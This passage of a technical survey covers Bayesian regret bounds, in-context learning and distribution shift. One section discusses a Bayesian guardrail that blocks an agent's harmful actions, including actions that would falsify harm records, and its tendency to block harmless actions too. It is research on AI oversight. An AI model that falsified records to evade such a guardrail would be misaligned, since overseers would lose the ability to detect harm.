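To illustrate the method, Cohen and colleagues simulated an employee who chooses restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. Each choice consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Clients quit if their recommendations clearly stop matching these probabilities. The learner had 531,441 possible models of the employee and used α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, with about 12,300 client requests expected, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

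The theorem guarantees far less than this performance. If the models have equal prior weights, its limit on the sum of θ³ is about 10⁵⁰. The guarantee against bad events over many steps is even weaker. With two actions, w = 1/1,025 and α equal to a hundredth of w, the limit on a bad event's probability over 1,000 steps is below one only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−376,000,000). The result is therefore informative mainly about events that the demonstrator would never cause.

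Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The true model must be in the class, which they consider unrealistic in many settings, and α must be well below w, whose value is unknown. They suggest that an initial period of pure observation could raise the true model's weight, but this works only if the competing models make different predictions during that period. The demonstrator must also be available whenever the learner queries it.

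### Cautious estimates of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the same selection rule to a guardrail, a program that blocks another program's actions if they seem too dangerous. Each hypothesis, which they call a theory, gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail takes the highest probability from the theories the rule selects and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

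Suppose an action is harmless under a theory favoured at odds of 1,024 to 1 over the true theory, which puts the probability of harm at 90%. The Bayes mixture would estimate the risk at 0.09%, while the cautious estimate would be 90% if α is small enough for the true theory to be included.

The guarantee doesn't require i.i.d. data. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk of any proposed action never exceeds the cautious estimate. This holds because the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight doesn't increase on average when that theory generates the data, so the weight has a probability of at most δ of ever falling below δ times its starting value. Unless that happens, the true theory stays among those used to compute the cautious estimate. As before, the true theory must have positive prior weight, and setting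 α requires an estimate of that weight.

Bengio and colleagues apply this to a guardrail that learns from records of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records harm. The two make identical predictions as long as the records are accurate, so accurate data can't change their relative weights. If an action would falsify the records, the first theory may predict harm while the second doesn't. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block the action before any false record exists.

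One test of the guardrail used a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options, each with a random reward. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. The agent starts with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses about how an option's features determine its average reward. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. For intermediate values, the results were similar to those of a guardrail that used the ordinary Bayes mixture. The theorem needs an α below about 0.0001 to give a 90% guarantee in this game, so the useful values of α may all be too large for that guarantee.

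Unlike the regret bound, this guarantee can still hold after the guardrail is frozen, because it covers every possible action at any given time, including the moment when training stops. If each theory's estimate depends only on the current input, the guardrail can keep using the theories it was using at that moment. Its estimates will remain valid with the same probability on inputs from any distribution, even when B is infinite. But a frozen guardrail can't learn that a theory is too pessimistic. If such a theory wrongly predicts that a common action is harmful, the guardrail will block that action every time. More data may not help even if the guardrail keeps updating, since some simple theories fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit this excess caution, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour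 might help.

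## What is lost when the learner only approximates Bayesian prediction?

A network with frozen weights satisfies the regret bound within one context if its predictions there match those of a Bayes mixture. Training the network on sequences from many tasks can bring its predictions close to the mixture's, and the remaining gap can be tiny for simple tasks. A small gap adds little error on average over the training tasks, but on a task that was rare in training it can allow hundreds of times as much error as exact Bayesian prediction.

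### Learning to infer the task

In a bag of coins, half land heads 20% of the time and half land heads 80% of the time. For each training sequence, someone draws a coin and tosses it 256 times, and a network learns to predict each toss from the earlier ones. The weights can't store which coin comes next, because every sequence starts with a new draw. But 68% of the training sequences that begin with heads have heads again on the second toss, so predicting heads with probability 0.68 gives the lowest log loss. The Bayes mixture gives the same prediction, because one head raises the weight of the 80% coin from 0.5 to 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

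The same holds in every context and for any collection of tasks. Let the prior weight of a task be its share of the training sequences, and let ξ be the Bayes mixture with this prior. For any predictor ρ,

average training loss of ρ = average training loss of ξ + D(ξ‖ρ)

where each loss is a total over a whole sequence and D(ξ‖ρ) is the divergence of ρ from ξ on training sequences. No predictor has a lower average loss than ξ, and a network that reaches the minimum predicts as ξ does in every context that training can produce. Its weights then stay fixed, but its predictions adapt as the context fills up.

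The hypotheses here are tasks, and the training data determine their prior. Bushnaq's bound instead uses settings of the network's weights as hypotheses, with a prior given by volume.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a network's error within a context into two parts. One is the gap between the network and the best Bayesian predictor, which better training can reduce. The other is that predictor's remaining uncertainty about the task, which shrinks as the context grows but not with better training.

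### Random programs as training data

If every training sequence is the output of a random program, the mixture is a universal prior, and a well-trained network approximates Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train networks this way. They wrote a programming language with seven instructions, ran random programs for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. Most random programs produce uninteresting output, so they tuned the sampling to produce 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that the tuned version still gives a universal prior, though for a different reference machine.

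Grau-Moya and colleagues trained Transformers, LSTMs (recurrent networks with a gated memory) and three other kinds of recurrent network. They trained each kind in three sizes, on 64 million sequences. Nobody can compute the exact mixture, so they compared the networks with an upper limit on its loss, based on the prior probability of the program behind each sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, but the researchers call it loose, so the result doesn't establish how close the networks came to the mixture.

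A second experiment compared neural networks with an exact Bayes mixture. The data were strings of bits in which each bit depends on a varying number of the bits before it. The context tree weighting algorithm computes the Bayes mixture for such strings, and the largest Transformers and LSTMs matched its total loss over 256 bits.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether networks trained only on random programs could do other tasks. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the Transformers showed a small gain in accuracy. LSTMs gained most on the strings from the second experiment. The researchers conclude that random programs contain reusable patterns but acknowledge that their experiments can't guarantee universal prediction.

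### How close do networks come?

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews several comparisons between neural networks and exact Bayesian prediction. In one, a coin's bias changes at unknown times, so the mixture must include switching hypotheses like those for the museum's new definition. Over 256 tosses, the networks' total loss differed from the exact algorithm's by only about 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits.

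Transformers need to be larger to predict sources with harder structure well. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) used sequences from an alphabet of 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of hidden values. The two values change independently, and every sequence has a new secret table that matches symbols to pairs. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian mixture's expected loss on the next symbol was 0.038 bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. Two-layer Transformers had an excess loss of 0.134 and 0.143 bits in two runs, slightly worse than a Bayesian learner that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer Transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits. This was only about 0.002 bits more than the exact mixture, but the same difference on every symbol would add up to about 2 bits over the sequence.

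Feder and Urbanke also tested networks on a source outside the training family. They trained Transformers with one fixed table and then shuffled the symbols. No hypothesis in the training prior fits the shuffled source, and according to a formula, the exact mixture should keep losing an extra 2.24 bits per symbol however long the sequence is. After 1,024 symbols, the mixture's extra loss was 2.30 bits and the Transformer's was 2.31, so the Transformer matched the mixture closely even on a source that the mixture predicts badly.

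A network can match the Bayesian prediction without matching the posterior, because different posteriors can have the same average. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, therefore recover the posterior from the network's own output. For a coin, they let the network continue a sequence many times by sampling from its predictions, and record the share of heads in each completed sequence. The distribution of these shares is the network's implicit posterior over the coin's bias. With no tosses in the context, the same procedure gives its implicit prior. For the coin, both were close to the exact answers.

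Their method also reproduces two known departures from Bayes. When the training tasks are a finite set drawn at random from a continuous range, the exact mixture for the training data gives weight only to those tasks. Networks trained on few tasks behave like this mixture, but networks trained on many tasks behave as if their prior covered the whole range, even though this raises their training loss. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network first behaves as if it had this broader prior and later specialises in the training tasks.

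These departures can help with new tasks. The exact mixture gives a new task zero weight, so its regret bound for that task is infinite. A network that predicts with the broader prior may still learn the task quickly. In the intermediate case, further training can lower the training loss while making the network worse at new tasks.

The evidence is less direct for large language models. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so tests on ordinary text can't separate Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts. Researchers can still test whether a model's predictions are consistent with each other. Suppose a model has seen some coin tosses and gives heads a 60% probability on the next one. If the model is Bayesian and the order of the tosses doesn't matter, its probability of heads on the toss after that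 must also be 60% when averaged over the next toss, with heads weighted 60% and tails 40%. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Falck and colleagues that found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models. *Position* (2026), which argues for Bayesian consistency in systems that coordinate AI agents, cites evidence that models update their stated beliefs in non-Bayesian ways when researchers manipulate the user's preferences.

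The regret bound can hold despite such violations. It holds whenever the product of the model's successive probabilities is at least w times the comparator's product, where w is the comparator's prior weight. A model can meet this condition without being exactly Bayesian, but low training loss doesn't ensure that it does so on every sequence.

### Small excess loss, large error

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much error this can allow. Suppose the network's average training loss is at most η bits per sequence above the minimum. Then, on any task with prior weight w,

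total expected squared error ≤ 1.10 · [log₂(1/w) + η/w]

where 1.10 is a rounded value of e · ln 2/(e − 1). For the exact mixture, the limit is ln(1/w). Take η = 0.01, which is about as good as the result for the changing coin, and a task with w = 2^(−20), or about one training sequence in a million. The limit is about 14 for the exact mixture and about 11,500 for the network.

The second term appears because the training loss counts each task only in proportion to its weight. If a task supplies one training sequence in a million, an extra loss of 10,000 bits on it raises the average training loss by only 0.01 bits. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggested in a footnote that an approximation would simply add its own errors to Solomonoff's bound. For log loss this is right if we measure those errors on sequences from the task itself, but the training loss averages them over the whole mixture, where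 the task hardly ever appears.

Li and Teng prove that no better analysis can remove the η/w term. They construct a bad network from a rare prefix, an opening to which the mixture assigns very low probability. For example, a task might always produce the same string of bits, beginning with a 20-bit code that almost no other task produces. The mixture then gives the code a probability q of about 2^(−20). The bad network copies the mixture everywhere except after this code, where it gives each of the next N bits a probability of one half. Each changed prediction adds at most one bit of loss, and only on sequences that begin with the code, so the average training loss rises by at most qN. The network can make N = 10,485 such predictions while keeping this increase within η = 0.01.

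On the rare task, the code appears every time. Each changed prediction is off by 0.5 for both possible bits, so its squared error is one half. The total squared error is about 5,240, compared with at most 14 for the exact mixture, and a person who relied on the predictor would guess about 5,240 bits wrong.

Under a universal prior, the limit grows in proportion to K + η · 2^K for a task whose shortest program has K bits. Each extra bit adds one to the first term and doubles the second. With η = 0.01, the second term is larger than the first once K reaches 10. Li and Teng show that this growth actually occurs for infinitely many tasks.

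The construction proves that a low training loss can't exclude such a failure, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. A network might learn a rare task well because it resembles common ones. Genewein and colleagues quote figures from Delétang and colleagues that show both possibilities. A Transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained on text, compressed Wikipedia to 17% of its original size but expanded image files to 216%. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, compressed the same images to 48%, compared with 62% for PNG, a format designed for images. Nobody knows what prior weight image data had in either case, so these results don't test the theorem.

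For short sequences, the limit may not constrain the network at all. A sharper version of the bound lowers the limit from 11,500 to about 7,900. But the squared error of one prediction is at most 2, so the network could be completely wrong on every symbol of a sequence of up to about 4,000 symbols and still stay within the lower limit. The guarantee also requires test sequences to be no longer than the training sequences.

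The work is new. Li and Teng say they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them. The rare-prefix argument is short enough to check by hand.

### When the mix of tasks changes

The average over the training tasks is far better. If we draw test tasks from the training prior, the network's average total squared error exceeds the exact mixture's by at most

η · ln 2

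which is below 0.007 for η = 0.01. Li and Teng derive this from an identity: the average error of any predictor is the mixture's average error plus the predictor's squared distance from the mixture on training sequences. Averaging the limits for the separate tasks would give a much worse result. For 2²⁰ equally weighted tasks, that average is the same 11,500 as before. The bad predictor doesn't contradict the lower figure, because it uses up almost its whole allowance of 0.01 bits on one task.

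The average result also holds for log loss, with an excess of at most η, but it fails for the squared Hellinger distance because the mixture doesn't minimise the average of that distance. The excess can then be of order √η.

In deployment, the mix of tasks may differ from the one in training. If no task becomes more than C times as probable, the average excess is at most

ln 2 · (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))²

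and therefore of order log C + Cη. Here the comparison is with a Bayes mixture that has the new task probabilities as its prior. The table gives this limit for η = 0.01 and for an exact mixture that still has the training prior.

| Largest increase in a task's probability (C) | Exact mixture | Network with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 28 |
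| 1,048,576 | 14 | 7,900 |

For modest changes, the network's limit is not much worse than the exact mixture's. In the last row, a task with weight 2^(−20) becomes the only task.

This theorem covers a change in the distribution of tasks, whereas in the bird example the inputs change. In Li and Teng's setting, a task generates the whole sequence, which here would mean both the photographs and their labels. A museum that photographs birds on lakes and another that photographs them in woods are therefore separate tasks, even if both use the feet rule. If training included both museums, C is finite. If no training task could produce a web-footed bird in a wood, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. An exact mixture that took the photographs as given would still have its limit of log₂(1/w) for the feet rule, but the training loss doesn't limit the network's errors on photographs that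 training could not produce. Genewein and colleagues also warn that a network may deviate arbitrarily from the exact mixture outside the training distribution.

All these results take η as given, and developers can't calculate it for a language model because they don't know the minimum possible loss. Li and Teng prove that if the training sequences are independent, the chance that limited data causes a large η falls exponentially with the number of sequences. But the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If every string of 20 bits is possible, their upper bound on that chance stays above 1 until there are more than a trillion training sequences.

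### Rare tasks, added data and fine-tuning

The theorem gives developers a reason to include more examples of important tasks that are rare in their data. If a family of tasks supplies one training sequence in a million and η = 0.01, the limit on its average excess error is about 7,600. If developers add real or synthetic examples until the family makes up 1% of training, the limit falls to about 9. Only the family's total share matters for this average, so the family may contain any number of individually rare tasks. The calculation assumes that the network fits the new mixture as well as it fitted the old one, which may take a larger network or more training.

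Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed mixing random-program data with existing datasets, and Li and Teng argue that their theorem supports this. The support is weaker for tasks that have only long programs in the chosen language. For exact Solomonoff induction, changing the reference machine adds only a constant to the bound. For a network trained on one machine's programs and tested on tasks weighted by another's, the limit is of order

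c + 4^c · η

where c is the largest difference between the two machines' program lengths for the same task. If c is 10 bits, 4^c is already about a million. If c is 3,000 bits, the length of the simulator in the earlier example, 4^c has about 1,800 digits. Real data on the important tasks avoid this factor because they give those tasks weight directly.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of tasks, also changes the prior. If developers train only on the new tasks, the old ones have zero weight in the new mixture, and the theorem no longer covers them. Developers often replay some of the original data to keep the network from forgetting it. With 90% new data, 10% replay and η still at 0.01, the limit on the average excess is 0.17 for the new tasks and 3.2 for the old ones. An even split gives 0.9 for both.

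Li and Teng also suggest that developers who know the category of each training sequence train the network to reduce the excess loss in the worst category instead of the overall average. An excess of η bits within a category then adds at most η · ln 2 to the average squared error there, however rare the category is. The network doesn't need to know the category at test time. If the categories of the training sequences are unknown, Li and Teng propose raising each sequence's total log loss to a power p of at least 2, so that very large losses count for more. The term η/w then becomes (η/w)^(1/p), with η measured in the new loss, and the limit gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

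## What do experiments show when inputs shift?

In experiments with small image classifiers, near-exact Bayesian prediction does better than ordinary training on familiar images but often worse on corrupted ones. The networks were frozen before testing, so the results don't contradict the regret bound, but they show how strongly the prior affects predictions on unfamiliar inputs. In other experiments, networks with random weights tended to compute simple functions, and ordinary training often arrived at the same functions as Bayesian sampling. But a simple function that fits the training data may be wrong once the inputs change.

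### Near-exact sampling on corrupted images

Most Bayesian neural networks use a rough approximation to the posterior. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) used a much more accurate method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It samples weights from the posterior by simulating a particle that moves through weight space and spends most of its time where the posterior is high. Every step uses the whole training set, so even small networks took hours on eight graphics processors. The researchers ran 100 iterations, discarded the first ten and averaged the predictions of the networks sampled in the rest.

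They compared the result with maximum a posteriori (MAP) training, which looks for the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density. With a Gaussian prior, this is ordinary training plus a penalty on large weights. They also trained deep ensembles, each averaging ten separately trained MAP networks. All the networks learned from clean images, either the handwritten digits of MNIST or the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The test images either were corrupted, for example by noise, fog or blur, or came from a different collection.

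The Bayesian networks beat even the ensembles on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, but did worse than a single MAP network on most of the corruptions. Every type of noise hurt them especially badly. On foggy or brightened digits, a Bayesian convolutional network (one that scans the image with small filters) with a Laplace prior did no better than random guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. When convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the Bayesian ones trailed both the MAP network and the ensemble by almost 20 percentage points.

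Some of the same researchers saw a similar failure in an earlier experiment with a bigger network, ResNet-20. The Bayesian version classified 44% of heavily pixelated photographs correctly, compared with 69% for MAP training, although it was over five percentage points more accurate on clean ones.

The Bayesian networks failed on some shifts but stayed competitive on digits that had been rotated, moved, stretched or slanted. Bayesian networks trained on CIFAR-10 also beat MAP-trained networks on photographs from another collection, STL-10, but lost to the ensembles.

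### Weights that training leaves alone

The pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black, with value zero, in every training example. A network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weights on these pixels don't affect its output on the training images, and the labels carry no information about them. If the prior treats each weight independently, the posterior for an edge weight is exactly its prior, however many digits the network is trained on.

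Each sampled network therefore has random weights on the edge pixels. These weights do harm only when a test image has noise at its edges, because each network then adds a different random amount to the signal. MAP training picks the most probable value for each of these weights, which is zero under a Gaussian prior, so edge pixels don't affect the MAP network's output.

Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't remove the disturbance, because the networks are nonlinear. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the edge pixels make a ReLU's input +3 in half the sampled networks and −3 in the other half. The average input is zero, but the average output is 1.5. In Bayesian linear regression the random contributions would cancel, and Izmailov and colleagues note that linear models are mostly unaffected for this reason.

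They prove that any exact linear relation among the training inputs has the same effect. Suppose two pixels always have equal brightness in training. The predictions on training images then depend only on the sum of the two weights, so the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. On a test image in which the two pixels differ, the predictions also depend on this random difference. For convolutional networks, only relations within the small patches that the filters cover matter.

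This explains why noise was so harmful, since it breaks such relations, while moving or rotating a digit mostly preserves them. In a test that supported this explanation, the researchers added noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. MAP accuracy hardly changed, while Bayesian accuracy dropped. With noise along the 50 directions in which the images vary most, the two methods were about equally robust.

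It also explains why cruder Bayesian methods had looked robust in earlier work. A deep ensemble averages MAP solutions, and several other popular approximations start from a MAP solution or stay close to one. These methods did well on corrupted images partly because of how they differ from the true posterior.

The researchers tried a more concentrated "cold" posterior, made by raising the posterior density to the hundredth power. It improved accuracy on some types of noise but reduced it on brightened digits, and made little difference on average.

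### Can this happen within the bound?

The test networks received no labels for the corrupted images, so the regret bound didn't apply to them. Even if they had received the labels, the bound would have allowed a large loss. Suppose the comparator ignores 100 edge pixels, each connected to 256 hidden units, and another network counts as a near-copy only if each of these weights is within a tenth of a prior standard deviation of zero. Each weight meets this condition with probability 0.08, which adds 3.65 bits to the weight-space description length, so all 25,600 weights add about 93,000 bits. Guessing at random among ten digits gives a log loss of 3.3 bits per image, or 33,000 bits for the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set. A learner could therefore guess at random on the whole test set without violating the bound.

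That condition is stricter than necessary because small errors in many weights partly cancel, so the true penalty is probably lower. But training on clean digits can't reduce the penalty, since those images leave the edge weights at their prior.

Unlike failures that arise when every hypothesis is wrong, this one occurs even though the class contains a good hypothesis. The MAP network handles the corruptions well, but the sampler gives it too little weight. The posterior is still correct given the prior and the training data. Under an independent Gaussian prior, edge pixels are as likely to matter as central ones, and nothing in the training data contradicts that. Similarly, in the bird example, ten photographs left the prior odds between the feet rule and the background rule unchanged.

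### Changing the prior

Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed a prior that depends on the training inputs. In any direction, the prior variance of the first-layer weights is

α · (variance of the training inputs in that direction) + ε

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. If the inputs never vary in some direction, the weights stay close to zero there. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

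The change consistently improved accuracy for a fully connected network on digits and a convolutional network on photographs, making both competitive with deep ensembles. It helped especially against noise. It helped little with convolutional networks on digits, which needed a second special prior. On photographs with altered contrast, the Bayesian network was still less accurate than one trained with MAP.

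The new prior puts almost all its probability on edge weights near zero, so the 93,000 bits in the example nearly disappear from the bound. However, a rule that does depend on the edges now needs many more bits. If the prior standard deviation of an edge weight shrinks to a hundredth of its former value, a single weight of the former typical size needs thousands of bits. This tradeoff is worthwhile for handwritten digits because people know that the edges don't matter, which the training labels could not have established.

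Izmailov and colleagues also tested the Laplace and Student-t priors, which allow occasional large weights, and neither solved the problem. These priors had seemed promising because ordinarily trained networks also have occasional large weights. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) cites these 2021 experiments and repeats their conclusion.

Other recent work uses approximate posteriors, so it doesn't directly retest the finding. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) fits an approximate posterior around a network trained on clean images. The posterior's predictions were competitive with other methods on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and on some of the 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions tested. Near-exact sampling had also handled rotation well.

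*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) starts from much the same diagnosis. If an input feature barely varies in training, its effect can't be distinguished from a constant, and the posterior allows both large and small effects. The paper argues that a model should become more uncertain when the feature takes a new value, and proposes a method, VIDS, designed to do this. On real and synthetic data, VIDS was more accurate than existing methods and better calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched outcomes more closely. But fitting it requires inputs from a shifted distribution as well as the training data.

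It is easier to detect an unfamiliar input than to label it correctly. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) reports large gains in detection. The method writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin ones and learns an approximate posterior over the factors. If the factors are 15 columns wide, a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix needs 30,000 numbers instead of a million. The method detected unfamiliar inputs better than a standard approximation that treats every weight as independent, and it used up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five networks. A guardrail could use such a detector to trigger a request for help, but the detector doesn't determine whether the network's label is right.

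Toure and Stephens also say that sampling methods require too much computation for large models. The 2021 result therefore comes from networks far smaller than those in current use, and it is still unclear how near-exact Bayesian versions of large networks would behave.

Wright, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation*, study a network that keeps updating, which is the setting the regret bound does cover. The network predicts an outcome and its uncertainty, then uses the true outcome to correct its weight distribution layer by layer in a single backward pass. They tested it on classification with changing data and on robot control, where a fixed policy can fail if, for example, a camera is damaged. The method was generally more accurate than similar ones, but it treats several quantities as Gaussian when they are not, so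 its updates are only approximately Bayesian.

### Do random weights give simple functions?

A Gaussian prior over weights contains no explicit preference for simple functions, but it can still favour them because many settings of the weights may compute the same simple function. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, and so 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

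The researchers drew 100 million random settings for a ten-layer network and recorded which function each one computed. As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, they measured each function's complexity K by how well a standard compression method shortens its list of 128 outputs. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

How fast the probability falls with complexity matters because there are so many complex functions. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. This is close to what the standard network did. If the probability instead falls only as 2^(−0.9K), level K gets a total proportional to 2^(0.1K), so functions of complexity 100 together get 256 times as much probability as those of complexity 20.

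Earlier studies had found the same preference for simple functions but could not vary it, so some other property of networks might have explained the networks' success. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. In the most extreme case, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but randomly drawn weights mostly gave complex functions.

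They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The weakly biased network made far more errors than the standard one on simple target functions, and both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked uniformly at random among all 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance, as expected from the No Free Lunch argument.

Larger networks followed the same pattern. When trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, deeper networks and those with more widely spread initial weights had higher error rates. These networks are too big for the full Bayesian calculation, so the evidence here rests on an analogy with the smaller case.

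### Copies of a small network inside a large one

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) proves a result of this kind by counting. Suppose a small "teacher" network produces all the labels, and consider a much wider "student" whose weights each take one of Q values, including zero. The student computes exactly the teacher's function if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the rest have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of the rest can take any of the Q values.

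For a network with one hidden layer and no added constants, the share of students that copy the teacher this way is

Q^(−(inputs × teacher's hidden units + student's hidden units))

Suppose the teacher has 5 hidden units and the student has 1,000, and both have 100 inputs and 16 possible values per weight. The exponent is then 1,500, and each weight takes 4 bits, so a random student matches the teacher with probability at least 2^(−6,000). Describing every weight of the student would take 404,000 bits.

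If p is the probability that a random student matches the teacher, then a random student that fits N independent examples has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

N > [ln(1/p) + 3 · ln(2/δ)] / ε

In the example, about 83,500 examples are enough for an error rate below 5% with 99% confidence. A bound based on the student's full size would need more than five million.

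This guarantee assumes i.i.d. data, but the count behind it does not. The copies agree with the teacher on every possible input, so by the regret bound, a Bayes mixture over these students would have a total log loss of at most 6,000 bits on any sequence the teacher labels.

Finding such a student by random search is impractical at this size. If matches really were as rare as one in 2^6,000, the search could need that many guesses. Random search is possible at a small scale. Buzaglo and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Chiang and colleagues, who sampled networks at random and kept those that classified every training example correctly. These networks did about as well on test data as networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the training loss. Gradient descent was therefore not necessary for good generalisation in those cases.

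### Does gradient descent choose the same functions?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the comparison function by function. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual way to train a network, and it estimates each adjustment from a small batch of examples. The task was to separate even from odd MNIST digits, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to all 100 test images, so there were 2^100 (about 10³⁰) possible functions.

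Researchers trained a million networks from random starting weights until each classified every training image correctly. They also drew a million samples from the Bayesian posterior, using a Gaussian process, a tractable model that describes extremely wide networks. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of test images on average, and the Bayesian samples 1.61%. The two methods produced 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. For the most common functions, the probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten, though the average function has a probability of about one in 10³⁰.

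The match held for more than one network and more than one optimiser. The researchers found strong correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews. On a small dataset of radar measurements, the average error was 4.59% for training and 5.41% for the Bayesian samples.

They conclude that the prior accounts for most of a network's ability to generalise, and that details of training matter less. This is good evidence for treating a Bayesian learner as a model of ordinary training on familiar inputs. However, the 100 test images came from the same source as the training images. Two networks that give the same labels to all 100 count as one function, even if they would label every corrupted digit differently.

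Results from Izmailov and colleagues suggest how large such differences can be. Near-exact sampling was about five points more accurate than MAP training on clean photographs, but 25 points less accurate on pixelated ones. Much of the difference depends on MAP training's penalty for large weights. Without it, training leaves the edge weights at their random starting values, just as posterior sampling leaves them at random draws from the prior.

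The match is also in doubt on familiar inputs. The Gaussian process represents infinitely wide networks, and Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences when they sampled finite ones. In his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) concludes that training approximates Bayesian inference for wide networks. He also examines how this approximation fails when training changes a network's internal representation of the input, which is called feature learning. The 2025 study of small functions also concedes that feature learning probably helps explain why neural networks beat other methods on large datasets, and that biases from training itself likely contributed much to the progress of models like GPT-4.

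### When the simple rule is a shortcut

A preference for simple functions helps if the true rule is simple. If it isn't, the network may learn a simpler function that also fits the training data. In the experiments with seven-bit functions, the standard network most often learned a function simpler than the target. It was trained on half of all possible inputs and got all of them right, so all its errors were on the other half.

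*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* notes that vision took millions of years to evolve and that engineers have struggled with it for decades. The paper argues that if a very simple rule appears to solve such a hard problem, the rule probably relies on a superficial feature of the particular dataset. Held-out test images from the same dataset won't expose the shortcut, because it works on them too.

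The paper proposes a prior that assigns lower probability to simple solutions when the problem is difficult. It can be applied by training a network too small to learn the real task. If the small network succeeds anyway, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. In the bird example, such a network might detect water but be unable to recognise feet.

A universal prior has the same problem. If the shortcut's program is 150 bits shorter than the true rule's and both fit the training data equally well, the odds still favor the shortcut over the true rule by 2^150 to 1. A frozen learner then repeats the mistake, as in the earlier shortcut example.

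A prior against simple rules would help here but would hurt where the true rule is simple. Choosing between this prior and one that favors simple rules requires knowing how hard the problem is, which the training labels don't determine.

### Longer inputs

Testing on sequences longer than any in training is a clean test of input shift when the labelling rule stays the same at every length. Parity is one such task. It asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which has a definite answer for a string of any length. If training stops at length ten, longer strings have zero probability under the training distribution, so the ratio of test density to training density is infinite for any longer string in the test distribution.

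For some kinds of rule, a preference for simplicity is provably enough to generalize from short inputs to longer ones. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string based on the state where it ends. If two automata with m and n states agree on all strings of length up to m + n − 2, they agree on all strings. The proof pools the states of both automata and puts two states in the same group if every continuation up to a given length gives the same result from both. At length zero there are at most two groups, accepting and rejecting states. If allowing one more symbol splits no group, then allowing further symbols won't split any either. Since there are only m + n states, the splitting must stop by length m + n − 2.

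If the true automaton has n states, a learner that is trained on every string up to length 2n − 2 and picks the smallest automaton that fits will be right on strings of every length. Parity needs two states, so the seven strings of length two or less are enough. The guarantee becomes less practical as n grows, because an automaton with 20 states requires all strings of up to 38 symbols, or about 550 billion strings.

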